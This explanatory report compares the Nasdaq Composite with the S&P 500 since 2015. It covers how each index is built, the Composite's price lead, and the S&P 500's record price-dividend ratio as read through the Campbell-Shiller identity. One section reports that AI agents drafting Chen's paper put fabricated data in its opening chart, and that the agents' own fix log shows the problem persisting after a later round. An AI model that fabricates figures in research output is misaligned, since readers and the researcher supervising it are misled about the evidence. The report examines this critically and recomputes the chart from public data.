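# Valuation gaps between AI-heavy and broader US share indices since 2015

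## What do the two indices measure, and what is a valuation gap?

A stock market index is a number that tracks the combined value of a group of shares. The Nasdaq Composite covers nearly every share listed on the Nasdaq, a US exchange, and technology companies account for most of its value. The S&P 500 covers 500 large US companies from every industry, and investors commonly use it to represent the whole US market.

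People arguing over whether investors are paying extra for artificial intelligence often point out that since 2015 the Composite has risen much faster than the S&P 500, and that the price of the S&P 500 has climbed to a record multiple of the dividends its companies pay. How useful either observation is as evidence about AI depends on how the providers construct the indices, and on the difference between a share's price and its valuation.

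### The Nasdaq Composite

Nasdaq, Inc., which runs the exchange, also publishes the index. The index includes any common share, from any country or industry, that trades exclusively on that exchange, with no minimum size or profit test (Nasdaq, 2025). A share qualifies after one day of trading, and Nasdaq updates the membership every trading day. The index excludes funds, preferred shares, warrants and similar instruments.

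Each stock's weight is its price times its total shares outstanding, divided by the total value of all stocks in the index. If a company makes up 10% of the index, a 1% rise in its share price raises the index by 0.1%. To get the published level, Nasdaq divides the total value by a scaling number called the divisor. When a company joins, Nasdaq adjusts the divisor so that only later changes in the company's share price affect the level. For example, if the members are worth $1,000 billion and the divisor is 10 billion, the level is 100. If a company worth $100 billion joins, the total becomes $1,100 billion and Nasdaq raises the divisor to 11 billion, which keeps the level at 100.

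An index's level therefore means nothing by itself. The Composite started at 100 in 1971, while the S&P 500 has a base value of 10 for 1941 to 1943. Analysts compare them using the relative price ratio, which is the Composite's level divided by the S&P 500's, usually rescaled to 100 at a starting date. If the Composite rises from 5,000 to 20,000 while the S&P 500 rises from 2,000 to 6,000, the ratio rises from 2.5 to 3.33, or from 100 to 133 after rescaling.

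The label "AI-heavy" describes what the Composite happens to contain, since no rule favours AI or technology. On 30 June 2026, according to a fact sheet from Nasdaq (2026), the index held 3,374 securities. The 482 in the technology industry made up 63.5% of its value, and the 902 in health care made up 5%. The ten largest holdings, which belong to nine companies, made up 53%:

| Company | Weight in the Composite, 30 June 2026 |
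| --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 10.59% |
| Apple | 9.29% |
| Alphabet (two share classes) | 8.76% |
| Microsoft | 6.06% |
| Amazon | 5.61% |
| Broadcom | 3.92% |
| Tesla | 3.45% |
| Micron | 2.85% |
| SpaceX | 2.76% |

Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron sell chips that go into AI data centres. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, the owner of Google, build AI models and rent out the computers that run them. All six are also in the S&P 500, where they carry less weight. By comparison, technology makes up 39.5% of Nasdaq's broad US market index under the same industry classes, according to a Nasdaq fact sheet from some months earlier.

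"AI-heavy" is still a loose description, because none of the eleven industries in Nasdaq's classification is AI. The 63.5% is the share in technology. That includes Apple, although it mostly sells phones, but not Amazon, which counts as a consumer company although it is one of the largest providers of computing for AI. The AI share depends on which companies are counted as AI companies.

Newspapers also say "the Nasdaq" when they mean the Nasdaq-100, a separate index. It is designed to track 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the exchange and uses a modified weighting scheme (Nasdaq, 2026). The two Nasdaq indices usually move closely together, but figures for one do not apply to the other.

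### The S&P 500

A committee at S&P Dow Jones Indices chooses the members of the S&P 500. The firm's *S&P U.S. Indices Methodology* (2026) lists the conditions a company must meet to be considered. The company must be based in the US and, as of February 2026, be worth at least $22.7 billion. It must have made a profit under standard US accounting rules in the latest quarter and over the latest four quarters combined. At least a tenth of its shares must be available to ordinary investors, its shares must trade actively, and a newly public company must normally have traded for twelve months. The committee can still turn down a company that meets these conditions, and it also considers the balance between industries. The conditions apply only to entry, so a member that later falls short can stay.

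The two indices also weight companies differently. S&P Dow Jones Indices counts only the float, meaning the shares that are free to trade. If a company has 100 million shares and its founders hold 15 million that they do not trade, the S&P index counts 85 million, while the Composite would count all 100 million.

These differences mattered mostly for small companies until 2026, when they began to matter for very large ones. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) asked market participants whether to shorten the twelve-month wait to six months, and whether to waive the profit and float conditions for "MegaCap" companies. In June it announced that it would keep all three conditions unchanged. SpaceX went public that month and was the tenth-largest holding in the Composite by 30 June, but it cannot join the S&P 500 before June 2027.

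Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, followed on 19 November and was worth $1.5 trillion as trading began (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). Under the one-day rule, its shares became eligible for the Composite on the next trading day, but they cannot join the S&P 500 until at least November 2027. Until then, changes in its share price will affect only the Composite.

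A share must trade for a day before it can enter the Composite, so the index never includes first-day gains. Anthropic's shares, for example, opened their first day at $111.50, 34% above the offer price of $83, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company raised $81.3 billion, roughly 5% of its value as trading began. The Composite counts every outstanding share of the listed class, including those that insiders cannot yet sell, so a new listing like this can carry a large weight while few of its shares change hands.

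### Returns and multiples

The Composite and the S&P 500, as quoted in news reports, are price indices, which leave out dividends. A total return version assumes that investors reinvest each dividend in the index. In 2025 the Composite's price gain was 20.36%, and its total return was 21.14% according to the data vendor YCharts (2026).

A valuation multiple is a price divided by some measure of what the company earns or pays out. Suppose a share costs $100 today and cost $80 a year ago. Over the past twelve months the company earned $5 a share and paid $2 of it as dividends. Analysts expect it to earn $6.25 a share over the next twelve months. Over the past ten years its earnings averaged $4 a share in today's money.

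| Measure | Definition | The invented share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price gain | Change in price alone, as in a price index | $20 on $80 = 25% |
| Total return | Change in price plus dividends | $22 on $80 = 27.5% |
| Dividend yield | Past twelve months' dividends as a percentage of price | $2 / $100 = 2% |
| Price-dividend ratio | Price divided by past twelve months' dividends | $100 / $2 = 50 |
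| Trailing price-earnings ratio | Price divided by past twelve months' earnings | $100 / $5 = 20 |
| Forward price-earnings ratio | Price divided by forecast earnings, usually for the next twelve months | $100 / $6.25 = 16 |
| Cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio | Price divided by the ten-year average of inflation-adjusted earnings | $100 / $4 = 25 |

So the same share on the same day has a price-earnings ratio of 16, 20 or 25, depending on which row of the table is used. People sometimes disagree about whether the market is expensive only because they are using different rows.

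A weakness of the dividend measures is that they depend on how companies choose to return money to shareholders. If the invented company also spent $3 a share on buying back its own stock, its total payout would be $5 a share, and its price would be 20 times that payout, compared with 50 times dividends alone. The Composite's total return and price gain imply a dividend yield of about 0.65% for 2025, down from about 1.1% for 2019. Investors may have been paying more for each dollar of profit in 2025, companies may have been paying out a smaller part of their profits, or companies with low dividends may have come to make up more of the index. The yield alone can't show which of these explains the drop.

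The forward ratio is only as accurate as the earnings forecast. If the company earns $5 instead of the forecast $6.25, a buyer who thought the ratio was 16 paid 20 times earnings.

The economist Robert Shiller popularised the cyclically adjusted ratio to deal with recessions, when profits can fall much further than prices. Suppose the invented company's earnings drop from $5 to $1 and its price from $100 to $60. The trailing ratio jumps from 20 to 60, so the share looks three times as expensive after the crash. The ten-year average would slip to about $3.80, and the cyclically adjusted ratio would fall from 25 to 16. The drawback is that a fast-growing company's ten-year average lags far behind its current earnings, so its cyclically adjusted ratio is high even when its price is modest relative to current profits. This is a concern for an index dominated by Nvidia.

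The price-earnings ratio of an index is the total value of its members divided by their total earnings, not the average of their ratios. Two companies worth $100 billion each, one earning $2 billion and the other $10 billion, have ratios of 50 and 10, but their combined ratio is 200/12, or about 17. Losses reduce total earnings, which affects the two indices unequally because the Composite admits companies that have never made a profit. Some data vendors leave loss-making companies out of the calculation, which lowers the published ratio. Any comparison of the Composite's ratio with the S&P 500's needs to treat losses the same way for both.

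### A price lead and a valuation gap

A share's price equals its earnings multiplied by its price-earnings ratio. Growth in the price is therefore growth in earnings times growth in the multiple:

(new price / old price) = (new earnings / old earnings) × (new multiple / old multiple)

Two invented companies, Alder, which designs chips, and Birch, which supplies water, both start at $100 a share with earnings of $5 a share, a price-to-earnings ratio of 20. Five years later, Alder earns $10 a share and trades at $200, while Birch still earns $5 and trades at $100. Alder's price has doubled relative to Birch's, but there is no valuation gap because both companies still trade at 20 times earnings.

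If Alder's share still doubled to $200 but its earnings reached only $6.25, its ratio would be 32 against Birch's 20. The price would have doubled through a 1.25-fold rise in earnings and a 1.6-fold rise in the ratio. A chart of relative prices would look the same as before. If Alder had instead traded at 40 times earnings from the start, and both companies' share prices and earnings had then grown by 10%, there would be a wide valuation gap but no price lead.

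The ratio of the Composite's price to the S&P 500's measures a price lead. Comparing the two indices' valuations also requires data on their earnings or payouts.

Even a true valuation gap need not be a mistake by investors. The Gordon growth model, a standard simplification, assumes that dividends grow at a constant rate *g* forever and that investors require a yearly return *r*. The price is then next year's dividend divided by (*r* − *g*). With a required return of 8% and growth of 5%, a share is worth about 33 times next year's dividend. It is worth 50 times if expected growth rises to 6%, or if the required return falls to 7% while growth stays at 5%. Small changes in expected growth or required return can therefore change the multiple a great deal, and it is impossible to tell from the multiple alone which one changed.

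An AI premium is the part of a share's valuation multiple that is due to expectations or fears about AI, such as a belief that AI will make Nvidia's profits grow faster. A technology revaluation is a change in the multiples of technology shares in general, whatever its cause. For example, lower interest rates could produce one without any change in views about AI.

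## How far has the Nasdaq Composite outrun the S&P 500, and when?

Andrew Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite has risen "roughly 50% more" than the S&P 500 since 2015, and it describes a valuation gap "widening since 2023". A chart near the start of the paper plots the ratio of the Composite's price to the S&P 500's, which starts at 100 in January 2015 and climbs. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, proposes that investors buy AI shares partly as insurance against losing their income to AI.

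By the end of 2025 the Nasdaq Composite had outrun the S&P 500 by 48%. The lead had already reached 49% at the end of 2020, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but it shrank to 19% by the end of 2022 and grew back over the next three years. In the autumn of 2026 it shrank again, and on 4 December it was 44%.

### Where Chen's chart comes from

AI agents drew the chart and wrote most of the paper. Chen gave them a page-and-a-half outline and 25 tests. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in a loop in which one planned improvements to the draft, a second made them, and others tested the result and sent it back if anything failed. Chen started the loop from the most promising of several drafts and stopped it after 36 rounds, when two tests were still failing. He also corrected a few errors by hand.

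Chen published a log of what each round fixed. The first round's list includes "Opening figure uses fabricated data". The fourth round's list repeats that entry with the word "still" added, so either the first repair failed or a later round undid it.

The sources in the published caption are real. The Composite comes from FRED (the free data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis) and the S&P 500 from Robert Shiller's dataset. Fabricated data does not appear in the log after the fourth round, and Chen writes that later failures were rarely about facts. But one of the paper's propositions is wrong as stated because of a mistake in Chen's own outline, and none of the test agents caught it. The chart is easy to recompute because it needs only two public series.

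### The ratio from 2014 to 2026

The table below uses closing levels on the last trading day of each year, except in the last row, which uses the close on 4 December 2026 from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The Composite's starting level, 4,736.05 on 31 December 2014, is from FRED's *NASDAQ Composite Index (NASDAQCOM)*. The S&P 500 closes for 2018 to 2024 are from StatMuse's *sandp 500 yearly price since 2018*, and its other year-end closes are calculated from the index's annual price changes.

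| Date | Nasdaq Composite | S&P 500 | Ratio | Ratio, end of 2014 = 100 | Change in ratio since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2014 | 4,736 | 2,059 | 2.30 | 100 | |
| End of 2015 | 5,007 | 2,044 | 2.45 | 107 | +6.5% |
| End of 2016 | 5,383 | 2,239 | 2.40 | 105 | −1.9% |
| End of 2017 | 6,903 | 2,674 | 2.58 | 112 | +7.4% |
| End of 2018 | 6,635 | 2,507 | 2.65 | 115 | +2.5% |
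| End of 2019 | 8,973 | 3,231 | 2.78 | 121 | +4.9% |
| End of 2020 | 12,888 | 3,756 | 3.43 | 149 | +23.6% |
| End of 2021 | 15,645 | 4,766 | 3.28 | 143 | −4.3% |
| End of 2022 | 10,466 | 3,840 | 2.73 | 119 | −17.0% |
| End of 2023 | 15,011 | 4,770 | 3.15 | 137 | +15.4% |
| End of 2024 | 19,311 | 5,882 | 3.28 | 143 | +4.3% |
| End of 2025 | 23,242 | 6,846 | 3.40 | 148 | +3.4% |
| 4 December 2026 | 24,187 | 7,297 | 3.31 | 144 | −2.4% |

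The Composite beat the S&P 500 in eight of the eleven full years, but its lead grew unevenly. From 2015 to 2019, the ratio of the Composite to the S&P 500 rose by about 4% a year. In 2020 alone it rose by 24%, because the Composite gained 44% and the S&P 500 gained 16%. Generative AI products for the public were not yet a cause of that jump.

Over the next two years the ratio fell by more than it had jumped, ending 2022 at 2.73, slightly below its level of 2.78 three years earlier. Both indices rose in 2021, but the S&P 500 rose more. In 2022 the Composite lost 33% and the S&P 500 19%.

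From 2023 to 2025 the ratio rose by 25%. That took it to 3.40, just under its level at the end of 2020.

So how much of the lead came after ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022? There are two defensible answers, and they are far apart:

- None of it, if the comparison is with the end of 2020. The lead was 49% then and 48% five years later.
- More than half of it, if the comparison is with the end of 2022. The ratio rose 19% in the eight years before that date and 25% in the three years after.

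Both calculations are correct, but they treat the fall of 2022 differently. If that fall was a temporary setback, the next three years were a recovery. But if prices at the end of 2020 were inflated and the fall corrected them, the later rise is new and needs its own explanation, for which AI is an obvious candidate. Prices alone can't show which view is right, since a rebound and a new enthusiasm would look identical in them. They do make it hard to attribute the whole lead since 2015 to generative AI, because a lead of the same size had already appeared without it.

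### Has the gap widened since 2023?

If "since 2023" means since the start of that year, Chen's statement is true of prices. The ratio went from 2.73 to 3.40 by the end of 2025. (Whether it is true of valuations depends on earnings, which the ratio leaves out.)

The Nasdaq Composite's gains relative to the S&P 500 have slowed every year since 2023. About two-thirds of the rise in the ratio between the two indices since the start of 2023 came in that first year. The ratio then rose 4.3% in 2024 and 3.4% in 2025, and fell 2.4% in 2026 up to 4 December. Measured from the end of 2023, it had risen only 8% by the end of 2025 and 5% by 4 December 2026.

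Much of the rise also only recovered what the Composite had lost to the S&P 500 in 2022. That recovery took two years, with the ratio at 3.28 at the end of both 2021 and 2024. Only the gains after 2024 took it above that level.

Year-end figures also miss the previous peak. On 9 February 2021 the Composite closed above 14,000 for the first time, at 14,007.70, and the S&P 500 closed at 3,911.23, a ratio of 3.58. The ratio was slightly lower, at 3.53, when the Composite set its record high on 6 October 2026.

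The Composite's lead also widened unevenly. The ratio of the Composite to the S&P 500 started 2025 at 3.28, fell to 3.07 on 4 April after both indices dropped sharply, and ended the year at 3.40. In 2022, 2023, April 2025 and the autumn of 2026, the two indices moved in the same direction and the Composite moved further. The ratio therefore partly reflects whether share prices in general have been rising, and a comparison that starts near a market low, such as the end of 2022, will tend to show a growing lead.

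### Percentage points and ratios

The impression that the gap has kept growing may owe something to how people draw it. Suppose an investor had put $100 into each index at the end of 2014. Leaving out dividends and costs, the holdings would have developed like this:

| Date | $100 in the Composite | $100 in the S&P 500 | Difference | Composite holding divided by S&P 500 holding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
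| End of 2020 | $272 | $182 | $90 | 1.49 |
| End of 2022 | $221 | $186 | $35 | 1.19 |
| End of 2025 | $491 | $332 | $158 | 1.48 |

From the end of 2020 to the end of 2025, the dollar gap between the two indices grew by three-quarters, while the Nasdaq's relative lead stayed about the same. (The dollar columns are rounded, so they don't subtract exactly.) A chart of both indices on a linear scale therefore shows the lines moving apart over those five years, while a chart of their ratio shows a dip and a recovery.

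The difference in dollars (or percentage points) grows even when both indices rise at the same rate. If both had risen another 10% from the end of 2025, the difference would have grown from $158 to $174, while the ratio would have stayed at 1.48. The ratio is therefore the better measure for two series that compound over a decade.

The phrase "50% more" has the same ambiguity. Over the eleven years, the Composite gained 391% and the S&P 500 gained 232%, a gap of nearly 160 percentage points. The Composite's percentage gain was thus 68% larger. The figure of about 50% fits only the ratio of the final holdings, $491 to $332, which is what Chen's chart plots.

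### The record of October 2026 and the fall after it

The Composite was ahead again through most of 2026. It first closed above 24,000 on 15 April and above 27,000 on 1 June, 32 trading days later. It then rose little for four months. On 6 October both indices closed at record highs, as Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026) reported, with the Composite just under 27,600 and the S&P 500 at 7,818.93. By then the Composite had gained 19% that year and the S&P 500 14%.

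Both indices then fell, and the Composite fell about twice as far. On 14 October the S&P 500 lost 1.1% and the Composite lost 1.9%, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026). That was the S&P 500's fifth loss in the six trading days since its record.

Part of the shift came from investors moving money between industries instead of leaving the market. On 20 October the S&P 500 rose 0.28% while the Composite fell 0.02%, and nine of the S&P 500's eleven sectors gained. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed on upbeat earnings* (2026) quoted Patrick Ryan, chief investment strategist of Madison Investments, who described investors "rotating out of those [AI] stocks" and into areas that had done better recently.

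November was worse. AI-linked shares rallied on the 27th and the Composite rose 2.31%, but both indices were still on track for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

The recovery continued on 1 December, when the Composite gained 1.31% and the S&P 500 gained 0.81%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). It had ended by 4 December, when Nvidia dropped 7.81% and the S&P 500's technology sector fell more than 3.8%. The S&P 500 lost 1.47% that day and the Composite 2.37%.

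| Close | Nasdaq Composite | S&P 500 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2025 | 23,242 | 6,846 | 3.40 |
| 6 October 2026 | 27,600 | 7,819 | 3.53 |
| 20 October 2026 | 26,425 | 7,713 | 3.43 |
| 27 November 2026 | 24,130 | 7,298 | 3.31 |
| 1 December 2026 | 24,800 | 7,404 | 3.35 |
| 4 December 2026 | 24,187 | 7,297 | 3.31 |

From 6 October to 4 December the Composite lost 12.4% and the S&P 500 lost 6.7%. That left the Composite up 4.1% for the year and the S&P 500 up 6.6%. With a few weeks left, 2026 could be the first year since 2022 in which the S&P 500 finishes ahead.

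New listings such as SpaceX, which so far count only in the Composite, make this year's comparison slightly harder to interpret than earlier ones. At SpaceX's end-of-June weight, a 20% fall in its shares would take about 0.55% off the Composite. That is small next to the moves since October, but not negligible next to the 2.5-percentage-point difference between the indices for the whole year.

### The choice of starting date

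Chen's chart starts in January 2015, when nothing particular happened to AI or share prices. The next table shows the Composite's lead measured from other starting dates.

| Starting point | Ratio at the start | Lead by the end of 2025 | Lead by 4 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2014 | 2.30 | 48% | 44% |
| End of 2016 | 2.40 | 41% | 38% |
| End of 2019 | 2.78 | 22% | 19% |
| End of 2020 | 3.43 | −1% | −3% |
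| End of 2021 | 3.28 | 3% | 1% |
| End of 2022 | 2.73 | 25% | 22% |
| End of 2023 | 3.15 | 8% | 5% |

The S&P 500 has slightly outperformed the Nasdaq Composite since the end of 2020, even before counting dividends. Measured from the end of 2022, the Composite is more than 20% ahead. A much earlier starting date could also erase that lead, since the ratio of the Composite to the S&P 500 was about 3.6 at the peak of the dot-com boom in March 2000.

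Whether the Composite has pulled far ahead of the S&P 500 in the 2020s depends on the starting date. It has when measured from the end of 2019 or 2022, but not from the end of 2020 or 2021. None of these dates is the correct one, but an argument that depends on a large lead should still hold when the starting date changes.

### Monthly averages and month-end closes

The two sources behind Chen's chart record prices differently. FRED publishes the Composite's daily closes, while Shiller's monthly S&P 500 price is the average of the month's daily closes. Chen probably used Shiller's data because FRED's agreement with S&P Dow Jones Indices limits it to ten years of daily S&P 500 history, which in 2026 no longer reaches back to January 2015.

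Readers cannot tell from the caption how the agents turned the daily Composite figures into monthly ones. If they took monthly averages, both series are monthly averages, but if they took month-end closes, each point on the chart divides one day's price by an average over about twenty days.

In January 2015 the S&P 500 averaged about 2,028 but closed the month at 1,994.99, while the Composite closed at 4,635.24. The ratio of the Composite to the S&P 500 is 2.32 using both closes, but 2.29 using the Composite's close and the S&P 500's average. Because the chart sets this first month to 100, the choice shifts every later point. The ratio of 3.40 at the end of 2025 would appear as 146 in the first case and 149 in the second. The error is too small to change the overall picture, but it is as large as the difference between the chart's values at the end of 2020 and the end of 2025.

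Averaging both series is harmless over long periods but can distort single years. The financial data site DQYDJ publishes annual returns that appear to compare one December's average with the next. It gives a 35.5% rise for the Composite in 2023, compared with 43.4% between year-end closes. Prices fell during December 2022, so that month's average was well above its final close and gave a higher starting point. For the S&P 500, DQYDJ gives 19.8%, compared with 24.2% between closes. Using averages lowers that year's gain in the ratio of the Composite to the S&P 500 from 15% to 13%.

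The distortions cancel out over all eleven years. Compounding the December-average returns from 2015 to 2025 gives the Composite a 48% lead over the S&P 500, the same as using year-end closes.

Averaging over longer periods causes larger distortions. In FRED's annual averages, the Composite rose 28%, from 7,940 in 2019 to 10,202 in 2020, but from year-end to year-end, using closing values, it gained 44%. Annual averages therefore shift a large part of the 2020 rise into 2021, when the Composite was falling behind the S&P 500.

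### Dividends

Both series in Chen's chart exclude dividends, which overstates the Composite's performance relative to the S&P 500 because its companies pay out less of their value as dividends. This effect has little to do with how well the companies are doing. Suppose a company has 100 shares at $100 each and $500 of cash to return to shareholders. If it pays a dividend of $5 a share, each share is then worth $95. If it buys back five shares instead, the remaining 95 are still worth $100 each. Shareholders are equally well off either way, but a price index records a 5% fall in the first case and no change in the second. A total return index records no change in either case.

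DQYDJ's annual tables include total returns for both indices. Over 2015 to 2025, dividends added about 1.9 percentage points a year to the S&P 500's return and about 1.1 points a year to the Composite's. The difference compounds:

| December 2014 to December 2025, on December averages | Nasdaq Composite | S&P 500 | Composite's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 without dividends | $494 | $334 | 48% |
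| $100 with dividends reinvested | $548 | $403 | 36% |

Counting dividends therefore removes a quarter of the lead and makes the recovery since 2022 look less complete. With dividends reinvested, the Composite's lead over the S&P 500 was 41% in December 2020, 13% in December 2022 and 36% in December 2025, so it was still below its December 2020 level even before the losses of autumn 2026.

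## What does the S&P 500's record price-dividend ratio show?

A price-dividend ratio reflects what companies pay their shareholders, unlike the ratio of two price indices. On 17 September 2026 the S&P 500 stood at a record of about 94 times the dividends its companies had paid over the previous twelve months. The earlier record was about 90, in August 2000, near the end of the dot-com boom. In January 2015 the ratio was about 51.

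Dividend growth accounts for slightly more than half of the rise in the index between January 2015 and that September, and the higher price-dividend ratio accounts for the rest. The ratio covers all 500 companies, so it doesn't show whether investors value AI shares more highly than others. Falling share prices had since brought it down to 88 or 89 by 4 December 2026, just under the level of August 2000.

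### How Shiller built the series

Long-run charts of the ratio usually use a dataset starting in January 1871 that Robert Shiller compiled for his book *Irrational Exuberance*. DataHub republishes the data with his description of the method.

The monthly prices are averages of daily closes. S&P publishes dividends once a quarter as a total for the past four quarters, and Shiller fills in the months between along a straight line. Dividends are in index points, meaning the amount an investor would receive on a holding worth the level of the index. If the four-quarter total was 80 at the end of March and 81.5 at the end of June, he enters 80.5 for April and 81 for May. Dividends before 1926 come from a study by Alfred Cowles and his associates, who had only annual figures.

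One side effect is that April's dividend depends on June's total, which nobody knew in April. This matters little because dividends change slowly.

The ratios for the latest months are less certain because S&P has not yet published dividend totals for them. The data site Multpl, which extends Shiller's series to the present, uses the last known total until a new one arrives. In December 2025, for example, it was still using dividends through September. Dividends usually rise, so the newest ratios tend to be slightly too high. If dividends are growing at 6% a year, a total one quarter out of date is about 1.5% too low, and a ratio of 94 should be about 93.

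### The records of 2000 and 2026

The dividend yield is one divided by the price-dividend ratio, so a record high in the ratio is a record low in the yield. In August 2000 the yield was 1.11%. The median since 1871 is 4.19%, equivalent to a price-dividend ratio of about 24. In June 1932, at the bottom of the Great Depression, the yield reached 13.84%, equivalent to a ratio of about 7.

The S&P 500's dividend yield was 1.16% at the end of 2025, down from 1.28% a year earlier, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026). On 17 September 2026 it was 1.06% with the index at 7,709, according to Multpl, which implies dividends of about 82 points. Two weeks earlier, Fóri (2026) reported in the German investor magazine *Der Aktionär* that the yield was 1.04%, the lowest in the index's history, and attributed this mainly to price gains.

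The ratio reached a record because share prices rose faster than dividends, which did not fall. US companies paid $186.8 billion in dividends in the second quarter of 2026, and Randall (2026) reported in *US dividend growth hits 8.7% in Q2 as AI cash flows surge* that 97% of them had raised their dividend or held it steady.

The September ratio was about 5% above the record set in 2000. The estimated dividends could be off by only 1% or 2%, so the new record is probably real, although this compares a single day with a monthly average. The ratio did not stay at record levels for long after the S&P 500 peaked on 6 October. At the 4 December close of 7,297, dividends of 82 or 83 points give a ratio of 88 or 89.

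### Dividend growth and the rising multiple

The starting figure of 51 can be checked using a yearly table of S&P 500 prices, earnings and payouts published by Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University's Stern School of Business. It lists dividends of 39.44 points for 2014 and 43.16 for 2015. Interpolating linearly between them gives about 39.75 for January 2015. The index averaged 2,028 that month, and dividing that by 39.75 gives 51.

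From there to 17 September 2026, the price rose 3.80-fold, the product of a 2.06-fold rise in dividends and a 1.85-fold rise in the price-dividend ratio. On a logarithmic scale, where the two contributions add, dividends account for 54% of the rise and the ratio for 46%. If the ratio had stayed at 51, the same dividends would have put the index at about 4,170 instead of 7,709.

The multiple did not rise steadily. These are the year-end figures, calculated from the same table:

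| End of year | S&P 500 | Dividends (points) | Price-dividend ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 2,059 | 39.44 | 52 |
| 2016 | 2,239 | 45.03 | 50 |
| 2018 | 2,507 | 53.61 | 47 |
| 2019 | 3,231 | 58.80 | 55 |
| 2020 | 3,756 | 56.70 | 66 |
| 2021 | 4,766 | 59.20 | 81 |
| 2022 | 3,840 | 68.34 | 56 |
| 2023 | 4,770 | 70.07 | 68 |
| 2024 | 5,882 | 73.40 | 80 |
| 2025 | 6,846 | 78.51 | 87 |

At the end of 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT, the S&P 500's price-dividend ratio was only 8% higher than at the end of 2014, and dividend growth explained nearly all of the index's rise over those eight years. Over the next three years the index gained 78% while dividends grew 15%, so most of that gain came from a rise in the ratio.

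The record ratio is weaker evidence for an AI effect than it appears, for the same reason as the Nasdaq's lead. The ratio had already reached 81 at the end of 2021, before the public had generative AI products, and it rose only 8% over the next four years.

The price-dividend ratio has also risen since 2014 partly because companies pay out a smaller share of their profits. Dividends were 35% of earnings in 2014 and 29% in 2025, so the index's price-dividend ratio rose by 67% while its price-earnings ratio rose by 38%.

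### The Campbell-Shiller identity

In 1988 John Campbell and Robert Shiller worked out a formula that covers every possible reason investors would pay 94 times dividends when they once paid 51. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on bubble tests, gives the derivation. Andrew Chen, whose chart opened the previous section, is not part of that group.

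It starts from the definition of a return. An investor who buys at price P(t) holds a share worth P(t+1) a year later and has received a dividend D(t+1), so the return in logarithms is

r(t+1) = log[P(t+1) + D(t+1)] − log P(t)

Writing p and d for the logarithms of price and dividend, Campbell and Shiller approximate this with a straight line:

r(t+1) ≈ κ + ρ p(t+1) + (1 − ρ) d(t+1) − p(t)

The number ρ equals the average price-dividend ratio divided by one plus that average, so it is slightly below 1. At a ratio of 30, the postwar average for US shares, ρ is about 0.97. The other constant, κ, only corrects for the approximation.

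Rearranging gives today's ratio in terms of next year's:

p(t) − d(t) ≈ κ + [dividend growth next year] − [return next year] + ρ [p(t+1) − d(t+1)]

The left side is the logarithm of the price-dividend ratio. The same equation applies to next year's ratio, and to the ratio of the year after that, so one can keep substituting. Taking expectations leaves

log(P/D) ≈ κ/(1 − ρ) + Σ ρ^j E[Δd(t+1+j)] − Σ ρ^j E[r(t+1+j)] + lim ρ^j E[p(t+j) − d(t+j)]

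where the sums run over all future years, j = 0, 1, 2 and so on, E means "expected today" and Δd is dividend growth. The right side has four terms:

- **The constant**, κ/(1 − ρ), is the same at every date and can't explain a change in the ratio.
- **Expected dividend growth** raises the ratio. Growth in distant years counts for less, because ρ^j shrinks as j increases.
- **Expected returns** lower it. If investors settle for a smaller return on shares, they will pay more today for the same dividends.
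- **The bubble term** is what remains if investors expect the ratio itself to keep climbing forever. They then pay more than future dividends justify because they expect someone else to pay even more later.

Economists usually assume that the bubble term is zero. If it isn't, investors must expect it to grow by a factor of 1/ρ every year, or about 3% when ρ is 0.97. Bubble tests look for this accelerating growth, often in the price-dividend ratio.

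The formula is close to an accounting identity. It follows from the definition of a return, so it holds whether or not investors' beliefs are rational. It implies that a rise in the ratio from 51 to 94 must come from faster expected dividend growth, lower expected returns, a bubble or some mixture, but it can't distinguish between these explanations because they all produce the same ratio.

The record ratio shows how much expectations would have to change to explain it. The logarithm of the ratio rose by 0.61. With ρ at about 0.986, which corresponds to a ratio of 70, a permanent rise in expected growth or fall in expected returns of only 0.9 percentage points a year would explain the increase. If the higher growth lasted just ten years, it would have to be about 6.5 points a year. Dividends grew by 6.4% a year between January 2015 and September 2026. If investors in 2015 expected roughly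 that, investors in 2026 would need to expect growth of more than 13% a year for a decade for temporary growth alone to justify the new ratio.

That seems a lot, though it is possible if AI raises profits as much as its developers hope. Chen and colleagues consider a new technology that raises dividend growth for a while and then fades. In their model, the price-dividend ratio rises well before the extra dividends arrive, without a bubble.

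Interest rates help a little in judging the second explanation. The ten-year US Treasury bond yielded 4.94% on 17 September 2026, according to Multpl, compared with about 2% in January 2015. Lower interest rates therefore can't be the reason for lower expected returns on shares. Investors would have to be accepting a much smaller reward for the risk of holding shares instead of government bonds. (Part of the increase in bond yields probably reflects higher expected inflation, which also raises expected dividend growth in dollars.)

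### Buybacks in place of dividends

A price-dividend ratio excludes the cash that companies spend on buying back shares, so it rises when they switch from dividends to buybacks. In the Campbell-Shiller formula, this switch appears as faster dividend growth. If buybacks retire 2% of a company's shares each year, its dividends per share grow about two percentage points faster than they otherwise would. A high ratio can therefore reflect expectations of faster growth in dividends per share even when investors have not become more optimistic about the business.

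The fix is to divide the price by total payout instead. The NYU Stern table has the figures from 2001:

| End of year | Dividends as a share of total payout | Price-dividend ratio | Price divided by total payout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 52% | 73 | 38 |
| 2007 | 29% | 53 | 15 |
| 2014 | 39% | 52 | 20 |
| 2019 | 39% | 55 | 21 |
| 2022 | 38% | 56 | 21 |
| 2024 | 39% | 80 | 31 |

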